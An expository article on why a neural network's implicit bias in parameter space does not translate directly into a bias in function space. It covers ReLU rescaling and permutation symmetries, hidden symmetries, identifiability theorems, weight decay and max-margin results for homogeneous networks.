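# Many parameter settings, one function: why a neural network's bias in parameter space is not directly a bias in function space

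## One function, many parameter settings

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Much of the theory of why trained networks also do well on new examples is about the parameters, such as the idea that training keeps them small or close to their starting values. But people who use the network care about the function, meaning which output it gives for each input. A statement about the parameters does not convert directly into a statement about the function, because many different parameter settings give exactly the same function.

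### Networks and the realisation map

Most of this theory concerns ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the neuron's bias, unrelated to the "implicit bias" below), and applies ReLU to the total. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. If h lists the outputs of one layer, the next layer computes ReLU(Wh + b), where the matrix W holds its weights and the vector b holds its biases. The last layer does not apply ReLU.

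All the weights and biases together form the parameter vector, θ. A network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output has 20 parameters, so each setting is a point in a 20-dimensional space. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces* (Lindsey, 2026) defines two terms. The realisation map sends a parameter vector to the function the network computes with it. The fibre over a function is the set of all parameter vectors that the map sends to that function. Two settings in the same fibre give the same output for every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the training examples.

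The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. It depends on the parameters only through the function, so it has the same value everywhere on a fibre, but training works by changing the parameters.

### Weight decay and implicit bias

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways. Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Biases*, illustrates this with a region of parameter space beside a region of function space, each containing many perfect fits. Most of those fits would be useless on new examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), an Inception-type image classifier reached 100% accuracy on training photographs with random labels and 9.78% on test photographs, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network reached 100% on the training photographs and 85.75%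 on the test photographs. A network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels could also fit the true ones and give arbitrary answers everywhere else. Something in the training keeps the network from reaching such solutions.

One candidate is weight decay, an explicit penalty on the sum of squared weights. Training then minimises

loss(θ) + λ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of squares and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice this amounts to shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe the version usual in language models: the optimiser AdamW takes a gradient step and then separately subtracts γλθ, where γ is the learning rate. The value λ = 0.1 has become more or less the default for pretraining. The purpose of weight decay has changed too. It began as a guard against overfitting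 in networks that went through the same data many times. In large models that often make only one pass, it serves mainly to keep the optimisation stable and help it converge.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since networks do well without it. Switching it off in the Inception experiment lowered test accuracy only from 86.03% to 85.75%. Researchers therefore became interested in implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, with no penalty written into the objective. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proposed it for deep learning, based on experiments that trained networks of increasing width with no explicit penalty. On the MNIST handwritten digits, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit every training example, yet test error kept falling as the width increased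 further. The paper suggested that the optimisation leads to solutions of low complexity "for some notion of complexity, perhaps norm".

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the term does not imply that the preference helps, since that depends on the data and the architecture. The suggestion about norms also has a more basic problem. A norm of the weights is a property of a parameter setting, whereas complexity must be a property of the function if it is to explain predictions.

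### Linear regression

This difficulty does not arise in linear regression. The model is f(x) = w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, with parameter vector w. Setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 makes the output equal to that input's weight. Two vectors w and w′ that give the same output for every x must therefore be equal, so every fibre is a single point.

Many functions may still fit the training data. In Zhao's example, the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 1, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/5, 2/5). These weight vectors give three different functions, which return 1, 0 and 1/5 on the new input (1, 0).

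Gradient descent from zero reaches (1/5, 2/5). The gradient of the squared error is the current error times the input, (1, 2), so weights that start at the origin can only move along the line through the origin and (1, 2). That line meets the set of perfect fits only at (1/5, 2/5). This is also the perfect fit nearest the origin. Its squared norm is 1/5, compared with 1/4 for (0, 1/2) and 1 for (1, 0).

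The general argument is the same. Gradient descent from zero only ever adds up multiples of the training inputs. Suppose it converges to a perfect fit w. Any other perfect fit has the form w + z, where z is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and by Pythagoras

‖w + z‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖z‖².

So w has the least Euclidean norm of all perfect fits. According to Montúfar, gradient descent from any starting point goes to the perfect fit nearest that point, again provided that it reaches zero loss. Zhao shows that the solution with weight decay penalty λ also tends to the least-norm fit as λ goes to zero.

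Here the norm of w is the steepest slope of f in any direction, so gradient descent from zero finds the gentlest linear function that passes through the data. That function may not be the best one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, the minimum-norm solution on raw MNIST images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Because the inputs differ, these results don't compare two fits to the same problem, but they do show that the size of the norm does not predict the error across problems.

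The easy translation also depends on how the parameters enter the model. Suppose we write the same two weights as squares, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and treat u as the parameter vector. Within the same family of functions, preferring small u is different from preferring small w, because the sum of squared parameters is now u₁² + u₂² = w₁ + w₂ instead of w₁² + w₂². Among the non-negative fits to Zhao's example, this sum is smallest at w = (0, 1/2), which ignores the first input. Gradient descent on u approaches that solution if it starts from positive values very close to zero and takes very small steps.

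### A single ReLU neuron

With a ReLU in the model, even one neuron has large fibres. Take a single input x and the function

f(x) = v·ReLU(wx),

with two parameters, v and w. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). Multiplying w by c and dividing v by c therefore leaves the function unchanged. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use this model to explain why the parameters alone do not capture the complexity of a function. Some settings and their squared norms:

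| v | w | Function | v² + w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6·ReLU(x) | 37 |
| 2 | 3 | 6·ReLU(x) | 13 |
| √6 | √6 | 6·ReLU(x) | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | ReLU(x) | 100.01 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(x) | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 everywhere | 100 |

The function 6·ReLU(x) has no single parameter norm. Its fibre is the curve vw = 6 with w positive, and the squared norm along that curve ranges from 12 to arbitrarily large values. At (600, 0.01), it is just above 360,000. Martinet and Bungert (2026) make the same observation in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* for networks with a whole hidden layer of such neurons. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) compares the redundancy from rescaling to gauge freedom in physics, where different descriptions represent the same physical state. Reordering the neurons in a layer also creates redundancy, and Zhao,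 Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue other sources in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

A smaller norm also does not mean a simpler function. ReLU(x) is one-sixth as steep as 6·ReLU(x), but the setting (10, 0.1) for ReLU(x) has more than eight times the squared norm of the setting (√6, √6) for 6·ReLU(x). The zero function, surely the simplest of all, can have any norm.

A small norm does carry some information, in one direction. Since (|v| − |w|)² cannot be negative,

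v² + w² ≥ 2|vw|,

and |vw| is the steepness of the function. A squared norm of 12 rules out any slope above 6. A squared norm of 100 rules out slopes above 50 and is compatible with everything below, including zero. Equality holds when |v| = |w|, so the cheapest way to write a function of slope a costs 2|a|. That minimum, unlike the norm of a particular setting, depends on the function alone, and it is the idea behind what Ongie and Parhi call the representation cost.

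### Which setting, and which function

Training can reduce the norm of the weights with or without changing the network's predictions. Going from (6, 1) to (√6, √6) reduces the squared norm from 37 to 12 but changes no prediction, because both settings lie in the same fibre. Going from (√6, √6) to (1, 1) reduces it from 12 to 2 and moves to a different fibre, so the output at x = 1 drops from 6 to 1. Predictions depend only on which fibre training reaches, not on which setting it reaches within that fibre.

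Weight decay usually affects both the parameter setting and the function. Suppose we fit the single neuron to one example, with input 1 and target 6, by minimising (f(1) − 6)² + λ(v² + w²). Every perfect fit satisfies vw = 6, so all perfect fits compute the same function. For small λ, the solution has v = w and slope 6 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the slope to 5.9, which is visible in the outputs, and also makes the two weights equal, which is not. As λ approaches zero, the slope returns to 6 but the weights stay equal.

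With a second neuron, the vanishing penalty can favor one function over others that fit the data equally well. The network can now compute 6·ReLU(x) + s·ReLU(−x), which fits the example for every value of s because the second term is zero at x = 1. For a given s, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 12 + 2|s|. Weight decay with λ close to zero therefore selects s = 0, so the network predicts 0 for negative inputs.

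Martinet and Bungert prove a general form of this selection for one hidden layer and a broad class of losses. As λ goes to zero, the minimisers of the penalised objective stay bounded and can only accumulate at settings with the least norm among those that minimise the loss. The theorem concerns exact minimisers, which gradient descent may not reach. It also shows only that the selected function has a least-norm setting, and does not describe what such a function looks like.

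The position within the fibre doesn't affect a finished network's outputs, but it can affect how the function changes during training. The single neuron from before has slope a = vw on positive inputs. If all the training examples are at positive inputs, gradient descent with very small steps changes a at a rate of v² + w² times the negative derivative of the loss with respect to a. The function therefore starts to change about three times as fast from (6, 1) as from (√6, √6), though both settings compute the same function. In a network with many neurons, such differences in speed can lead to different final functions. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses this effect. Rescaling the neurons once, at initialisation, left the initial function unchanged but significantly improved training on some datasets and architectures.

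Getting from a bias in the parameters to a bias in the function takes five steps:

1. Find the fibres. For the single neuron with positive w, they are the curves on which vw is constant.
2. Establish what training minimises, if it minimises anything. With weight decay, the sum of squares is the obvious candidate.
3. Minimise that quantity within each fibre, which gives one number per function: 2|a| for slope a.
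4. Describe the number as a property of functions, here steepness, without mentioning the parameters.
5. Check in a trained network that the function has the property.

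## Finding all the parameter settings that compute the same function

A symmetry is a change of the parameters that leaves the network's function unchanged. Applying symmetries to one setting gives other members of its fibre, the set of all settings that compute the same function, and a complete list of symmetries gives the whole fibre. Some symmetries follow from the architecture and apply at every setting. Others exist only at particular settings, such as those where a neuron outputs zero for every input, and are much harder to list.

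### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

Take a network with one hidden layer of h neurons,

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ applies the same activation function to every neuron. Row i of W₁ and entry i of b₁ hold the incoming weights and bias of neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Reordering the neurons means reordering these rows and columns together. If P is the matrix that carries out the reordering, the new parameters are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ, and

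W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁).

The calculation relies only on σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), so any other invertible matrix g with σ(gz) = gσ(z) also gives a symmetry, with g⁻¹ in place of Pᵀ. Zhao and colleagues use a slightly more general form of this condition to derive most of the symmetries in their survey.

For ReLU, the condition holds for every diagonal matrix with positive entries, so each hidden neuron can be rescaled by its own factor, as in the previous section. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, does not allow rescaling, but it satisfies tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). The output therefore stays the same if we flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. A tanh layer with three neurons has 2³ = 8 combinations of sign flips and 3! = 6 orders, so it has 8 × 6 = 48 equivalent settings.

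In deeper networks the same changes work at each hidden layer. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) work out two common variants, convolutional layers and residual blocks, in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so all the outputs of one filter share a single scale factor. A residual block adds its input to its output, so the two must be rescaled together, and only the neurons inside the block can change scale independently.

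### Linear maps and attention

Between two matrices with no activation function in between, any invertible h × h matrix g gives a symmetry:

W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁).

The matrix g has h² free entries. If the product W₂W₁ has rank h, the largest possible, then varying g gives every way of factoring the product through h dimensions. At lower rank, some factorizations are not related by any g. For example, if the product is zero, W₁ can be zero and W₂ can be any matrix.

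Transformers contain such pairs in their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. An attention head computes a query vector xᵢW_Q and a key vector xⱼW_K for positions i and j. Their inner product,

xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ,

determines how much position i draws on position j. Only the product W_QW_Kᵀ matters here, so replacing W_Q by W_Qg⁻¹ and W_K by W_Kgᵀ changes nothing. The head then averages value vectors xⱼW_V and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and again only a product matters: W_VW_O = (W_Vg⁻¹)(gW_O). Each head has its own two matrices g, and the heads themselves can trade places. If the queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions, each product adds 64² = 4,096 free directions per head.

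Zhao and colleagues list another symmetry that many classifiers and language models have. The softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, gives the same result if the same constant is added to every score. Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix that produces the scores therefore doesn't change the probabilities. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights before such a layer by the same positive number also leaves the output unchanged.

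### Dead, duplicate and always-active neurons

A ReLU neuron is dead if its total is never positive for any network input. Its output is then always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. Its incoming weights can usually change slightly too. Dead neurons arise easily from the second hidden layer on. The incoming values there are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so a neuron with negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs zero. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values.

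Duplicate neurons have the same incoming weights and bias. If their outgoing weights are v₁ and v₂, together they contribute (v₁ + v₂)·ReLU(w·x + b), so the network's function depends only on the sum of the two weights. Outgoing weights of 1 and 1 therefore give the same function as 1,001 and −999.

A neuron in a later layer with positive weights and a positive bias is always active, so ReLU leaves its total unchanged and the neuron acts as a linear map. An invertible matrix can mix two such neurons in the same layer, as it can between two consecutive linear maps, as long as both neurons remain always active.

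In a ReLU network these are hidden symmetries, meaning symmetries that are neither reorderings nor rescalings.

### What each symmetry does to the norm

Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) preserves the length of every vector, so the squared entries of QW₁ and W₁ have the same sum. Matrices that reorder neurons or flip signs are also orthogonal, so none of these changes affects the Euclidean norm.

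Rescaling can make the norm arbitrarily large, as the single neuron of the previous section showed. For a neuron with several weights, let p be the norm of the incoming weights and bias together, and q the norm of the outgoing weights. After rescaling by c, the neuron contributes

c²p² + q²/c²

to the sum of squares. If p and q are positive, the minimum is 2pq, where the two terms are equal and the neuron is balanced.

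Every invertible matrix g is the product of an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric stretch, and only the stretch can change the norm of the weights. For example, if W₁ and W₂ are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix and g has rows (1, t) and (0, 1), then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ keeps the product W₂W₁ equal to the identity for every t, but the sum of squared weights becomes 4 + 2t². For the 64-dimensional head, rotations account for 2,016 of the 4,096 directions in each product, and stretches account for the other 2,080.

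| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Freedom | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Hidden layer with h neurons | h! orders | Unchanged |
| Sign flip | tanh layer with h neurons | 2ʰ combinations | Unchanged |
| Rotation | Between two linear maps | h(h − 1)/2 directions | Unchanged |
| Stretch | Between two linear maps | h(h + 1)/2 directions | No upper limit |
| Rescaling | ReLU layer with h neurons | h directions | No upper limit |
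| Common shift | Scores before a softmax | One direction per input to the layer | No upper limit |
| Arbitrary outgoing weights | Dead neuron | One direction per outgoing weight | No upper limit |
| Shifting weight between neurons | Pair of duplicates | One direction per outgoing weight | No upper limit |

If a network had only the symmetries that preserve the norm, all settings in a fibre would have the same norm. The norm would be a property of the function, and "training finds small weights" would be a statement about functions. This is true of some tanh networks. Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only symmetries of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no removable neuron. In 1994 Fefferman gave conditions under which a deeper tanh network's function determines its architecture and, up to the same symmetries, its parameters. The norm can vary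 if a neuron is removable. For example, changing the outgoing weights of two duplicate tanh neurons from 1 and 1 to 1,001 and −999 leaves the function unchanged.

### Reading the weights of a ReLU network from its folds

A ReLU neuron is linear on each side of its fold, the set of inputs where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. For a first-layer neuron with two inputs, the fold is a line in the plane. The fold's position determines the incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Across the fold, the slope of the network's output changes by the outgoing weight times the norm of the incoming weights. Rescaling the neuron changes neither the fold's position nor this product, so the network's function determines the product but not its two factors separately.

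The fold does not show on which side the neuron is active. Since ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, turning a neuron around changes the output only by a linear term, and linear terms from several neurons can cancel. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 1 + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x)

for every x. Both sides are networks with two hidden neurons, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. A cancellation like this requires an exact relation between the weights, which randomly drawn weights satisfy with probability zero. Mathematicians call a setting generic if it avoids a specified list of such coincidences. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Petzka and colleagues showed in 2020 that generic settings have no symmetries besides reordering and rescaling. They are identifiable: the function determines the parameters up to those two changes.

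With more layers, the folds also reveal the order of the layers. The fold of a second-layer neuron bends where it crosses the fold of a first-layer neuron, because the slopes of its inputs change there. At a crossing, the fold that continues straight belongs to the earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording used this in 2020 to reconstruct the parameters of deep networks from their functions. Their method requires the folds of each pair of neurons in adjacent layers to cross, and to be visible in the output around the crossings. Phuong and Lampert proved in the same year that identifiable settings exist in architectures whose layers never get wider. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick extended this to architectures with no hidden layer narrower than the input.

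These theorems do not rule out every other setting that computes the same function. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), Rolnick and Kording's argument shows only that no second setting satisfying the crossing and visibility conditions computes the same function. The theorem of Grigsby and colleagues relies on that argument and has the same restriction. Phuong and Lampert's theorem rules out other generic settings, but not exceptional ones. This matters for a norm because an exceptional setting might have the smallest norm of all the settings that compute the function.

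### Counting the directions that change the function

A ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters: 2·3 = 6 incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and one output bias. Each hidden neuron has one rescaling direction, along which the function does not change. That leaves 13 − 3 = 10 directions that may change the function.

Counting the numbers needed to describe the function also gives ten. Each of the three lines in the plane needs three numbers, for its direction, its position and the change in slope across it, and the output bias is the tenth. The parameter space has 13 dimensions, so the fibre of an identifiable setting is three-dimensional. It consists of 3! = 6 separate pieces, one for each order of the hidden neurons, and the norm is unbounded on each piece.

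For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters form a matrix. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter those outputs. The functional dimension at a parameter setting is the highest rank that any finite set of inputs can give. It cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, which removes one independent direction. For the 20-parameter network of the previous section, with hidden layers of three and two neurons, the maximum is 20 − 5 = 15, and the neurons can be ordered within their layers in 3!·2! = 12 ways without changing the function.

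Deng and colleagues connect this count to the size of the function space. They restrict the parameters and inputs to a bounded range and ask how many functions are needed so that every function the network can compute is within distance ε of at least one of them. For the network with 13 parameters, this number grows like ε⁻¹⁰/6 as ε shrinks, whereas counting parameters alone would suggest ε⁻¹³.

In wide networks, rescalings make up only a small fraction of the directions in parameter space, about one in a thousand for a deep network with 1,000 neurons in every layer. But moving along just one of these directions can make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the function.

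### How hidden symmetries arise, and how often

Dead neurons are one of four mechanisms that Grigsby and colleagues describe. Another involves two neurons in consecutive layers that are never active at the same time. The weight between them can then vary freely within some range. The network

ReLU(w·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1)

computes ReLU(−x − 1) for every w ≤ 0. When x is positive, the outer neuron is off, and when x is negative, w multiplies zero. No rescaling removes this weight, although setting it to zero is the cheapest choice.

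Later layers can also erase folds that earlier layers create. If every neuron in a later layer is off in some region of the input space, the output is constant there, so earlier folds in that region do not appear in the network's function.

The remaining mechanism applies when the outputs of a layer satisfy a fixed linear relation. Suppose the output vector h always satisfies a·h = k. A neuron in the next layer with weights w and bias b can then switch to weights w + ta and bias b − tk for any number t, since

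(w + ta)·h + b − tk = w·h + b.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by measuring the functional dimension of networks with random initial weights, using 5,000 draws for each architecture. When the input and all hidden layers had the same width, 25% of networks with three hidden layers had the maximum functional dimension at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. When the input stayed at five dimensions, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share.

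The measured rank can be lower than the true functional dimension if the sampled inputs miss a relevant region. The experiment used 100 times as many inputs as the maximum dimension, and the conclusions did not depend on that choice. A bigger limitation is that rank detects only continuous parameter changes that leave the function the same. Even when a network has full functional dimension, a distant parameter setting can compute the same function, as in the example with the two reversed neurons.

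The dominant mechanism is unclear. In several architectures, the measured dimensions clustered at values about one layer width apart. A dead neuron should lower the dimension by about twice the width, and a pair of neurons that are never active together should lower it by one. Neither effect matches that spacing, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect erased folds or linear relations between outputs.

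### Identifiable settings in almost every architecture

Grillo and Montúfar removed most of the restrictions on architecture in May 2026. They proved that every fully connected ReLU network whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two has an open set of identifiable settings. No other setting, generic or exceptional, computes the same function as a setting in this set, apart from its reorderings and rescalings. The highest functional dimension of every such architecture is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

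The proof starts by building one suitable network, layer by layer. The folds of each layer are almost parallel and do not meet within a chosen region, and each fold of the next layer crosses all of them. Every layer also has at least one active neuron throughout the region, so later layers do not erase earlier folds. These properties still hold after small changes to the parameters.

The next step is to show that every generic setting with that function has the same folds and the same order of layers. Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction therefore applies to all of them and returns the same parameters. The proof handles exceptional settings by counting dimensions. These settings form a set of lower dimension, so the functions they compute do too. Those functions cannot include every function near the constructed one, and removing them leaves an open set. The argument fails for layers of width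 one, because everything after such a layer depends on a single number and the folds cannot cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable settings at all.

One might expect that a network has extra freedom only if it is too large for its function. In tanh networks with one hidden layer, that is what Sussmann's theorem says. Grillo and Montúfar show that it is false for deep ReLU networks. Their counterexamples have at least two hidden layers, width at least two throughout and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Two neurons in that last layer are always active. If y is the output of the layer before, they contribute V(Wy + b), where W has two rows and V two columns. Inserting an invertible 2 × 2 matrix M gives

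VM⁻¹(MWy + Mb) = V(Wy + b),

which holds as long as the entries of MW and Mb remain positive. M has four free entries. Two of them correspond to rescaling the two neurons, and the other two are hidden symmetries.

Neither neuron can be removed, because the linear map VW has rank two and a single neuron can only produce a map of rank one. The general proof again counts dimensions. The functions in this family fill a set with two dimensions fewer than the full function space, whereas removing any neuron lowers the dimension by at least three, so a smaller network cannot compute most functions in the family. Finding the setting with the smallest norm for such a function involves choosing M as well as balancing each neuron.

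### A complete description for two hidden layers

For one class of deep networks, the fibres are now known in full, at least for generic settings. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. In that case the first layer can generically produce every vector with non-negative entries, so the second layer can be analysed on its own. A generic setting fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

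- some second-layer neuron has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights, which makes it dead;
- some second-layer neuron has a positive bias and only positive incoming weights, which makes it always active;
- there is one first-layer neuron from which every second-layer neuron has a positive weight, while all other second-layer weights and biases are negative.

The last condition produces a symmetry that involves both layers. Let the first layer compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the only second-layer neuron compute

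ReLU(2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1).

This neuron is off unless h₁ exceeds 1/2, so the fold of h₁, where h₁ is zero, never appears in the output, and moving it makes no difference. If the first bias increases from 1 to 1 + t and the second decreases from −1 to −1 − 2t, the function is the same for every t ≥ −1/2. The sum of the squares of these two biases is 2 at t = 0 and 0.25 at t = −1/2, and it grows without limit as t increases. The weights do not change, so a penalty that leaves out the biases is the same for all these settings. With a single second-layer neuron, turning first-layer neurons around and adjusting h₁ to compensate also gives a finite number of further settings.

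Because the conditions involve only signs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues can estimate how much of the parameter space is identifiable. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5% of any ball around the origin. The share is smaller for narrow networks. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the second layer has six weights and biases, which gives 64 sign patterns, and 34 of these (53%) satisfy none of the conditions.

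The description also yields an algorithm that decides whether two generic settings compute the same function, in time polynomial in the network's size. The algorithm will be hard to extend to wider or deeper networks. If the first layer is wider than the input, its outputs no longer fill a simple region, and the number of cases may grow exponentially. With more layers, checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers are identifiable as a pair, as are the last two, but the whole network is not. For attention layers, Grillo and Montúfar note only that the classification of symmetries has begun.

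### Open sets and trained networks

An open set contains every setting sufficiently close to any of its members, so an open set of identifiable settings has positive volume, and a random draw has some chance, possibly tiny, of landing in it. Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem, and their counterexamples show that settings with hidden symmetries can also fill open sets in the same architectures. The measurements at initialisation suggest that hidden symmetries are the usual case in narrow networks with five hidden layers.

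Deng and colleagues prove that, for networks with at least two neurons or channels in every hidden layer, combinations of reordering and rescaling are the only function-preserving maps of the whole parameter space that satisfy a strong smoothness condition. This is compatible with the extra freedom of a dead neuron because the theorem covers only maps that preserve the function at every setting. The extra freedom exists only at settings where the neuron is dead, and no sufficiently smooth function-preserving map extends it to the rest of the space.

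None of these results covers trained networks, and training may lead to the settings that the theorems leave out. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, weight decay with a vanishing penalty selected the function 6·ReLU(x), which needs only one neuron, so the other can be removed. If the removable neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value without changing the function. The fibre therefore has a hidden symmetry, even though almost every nearby setting is identifiable. Grigsby and colleagues left to future work the question of how functional dimension changes during training.

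Which parameter settings count as computing the same function also depends on the range of inputs. The identifiability theorems compare functions on the entire input space, but the pixels of an image, for example, lie between fixed limits. On a limited range, more neurons are dead or always active, and more settings give the same outputs on every input that can occur.

Balancing every neuron finds the lowest norm in the fibre of an identifiable setting, since reordering the neurons does not affect the norm. For other settings it gives only an upper bound, because a hidden symmetry may lead to a setting with a lower norm. In the network that computes ReLU(−x − 1), for example, balancing the neurons changes the size of a non-zero weight w but never makes it zero.

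## Establishing what training minimises

The fibres show which parameter changes leave the function unchanged. To draw a conclusion about the learned function, we also need to know which quantity training keeps small, and this depends on the loss, the penalty and the optimiser. With weight decay, that quantity is part of the objective. For a single ReLU neuron trained without a penalty, there is a proof that no such quantity exists.

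### Weight decay

The penalty on the parameters here is the sum of squared weights. Training only follows the slope of the penalised objective, so it can stop at a local minimum, where the objective is lower than at all neighbouring settings but not the lowest overall.

A single neuron can produce such a trap. Let f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), with target 1 at x = 1 and target 2 at x = −1. The neuron is active on only one side of zero, so it can fit only one of the two examples. If w is positive, the lowest value of the objective is 4 + 2λ − λ², and if w is negative, it is 1 + 4λ − λ². With λ = 0.1 these are 4.19 and 1.39. To get from the first solution to the second, w must pass through zero, where the loss is 5. Gradient descent with small steps from positive v and w therefore ends at 0.9·ReLU(x), although 1.9·ReLU(−x) has a much lower objective. The worse solution has the smaller sum of squared parameters,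 1.8 compared with 3.8.

Wherever training converges, even at a poor local minimum, each neuron is balanced, provided that the penalty includes the biases. The objective has zero slope there in every direction, including the direction that rescales a neuron. Rescaling does not change the loss, so the slope of the norm in that direction must also be zero, which happens only when the neuron is balanced. However, training selects a least-norm fit only if it reaches the global minimum.

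### Margins

For training without a penalty, classification is the case with the most theory. Each label y is 1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). The margin of an example is q = y·f(x), which is positive if the prediction is correct and grows as the output moves further to the correct side of zero. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵠ). This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the magnitudes of the outputs, and with them the weights, even after every prediction is correct.

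As the outputs grow, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. For a large margin q, the loss is close to e^(−q), so an example with margin 10 contributes e² ≈ 7 times as much as one with margin 12. If all outputs double, the margins become 20 and 24 and the ratio rises to e⁴ ≈ 55. Late in training, when the outputs are large, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins.

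For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some w classifies all the examples correctly, gradient descent converges in direction to the w with the largest margin relative to its Euclidean norm. As in linear regression, each function corresponds to exactly one w, so a bias in parameter space is directly a bias in function space.

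Training approaches this limit slowly, though. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports that after T steps the distance between the current direction and the limiting one is generally of order 1/log T, so the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the required distance shrinks. Rough agreement comes much sooner. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, proves a faster rate, but only down to a moderate error that depends on the data.

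### The theorem for homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Adding a bias in the first hidden layer preserves it, but later biases and skip connections break it. In a homogeneous network, the length of θ affects only the scale of the output, so the predicted classes depend only on the direction of θ. Directions can be compared by their normalised margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ.

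Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They assumed a homogeneous network, a logistic-type loss, and a training loss that at some point falls low enough for every prediction to be correct. From then on the loss goes to zero, the norm of the parameters goes to infinity, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Every direction that θ keeps returning to belongs to a first-order stationary point, or KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), of this problem:

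minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example n.

Solving the problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. If we scale a direction until its smallest margin is 1, its norm becomes the normalised margin to the power −1/L, so the direction with the largest normalised margin has the smallest norm.

At a KKT point, all the constraints hold and

θ = Σ μₙyₙ∇f(xₙ),

where ∇f(xₙ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The coefficients μₙ are never negative, and they are zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. It is easy to see roughly why gradient flow ends up there. With the loss e⁻ᵠ, the parameters move at the velocity Σ e^(−qₙ)yₙ∇f(xₙ). Once θ grows along a fixed line, its velocity must be parallel to θ itself. So θ is proportional to the same kind of sum, in which only the examples with the smallest margins still count.

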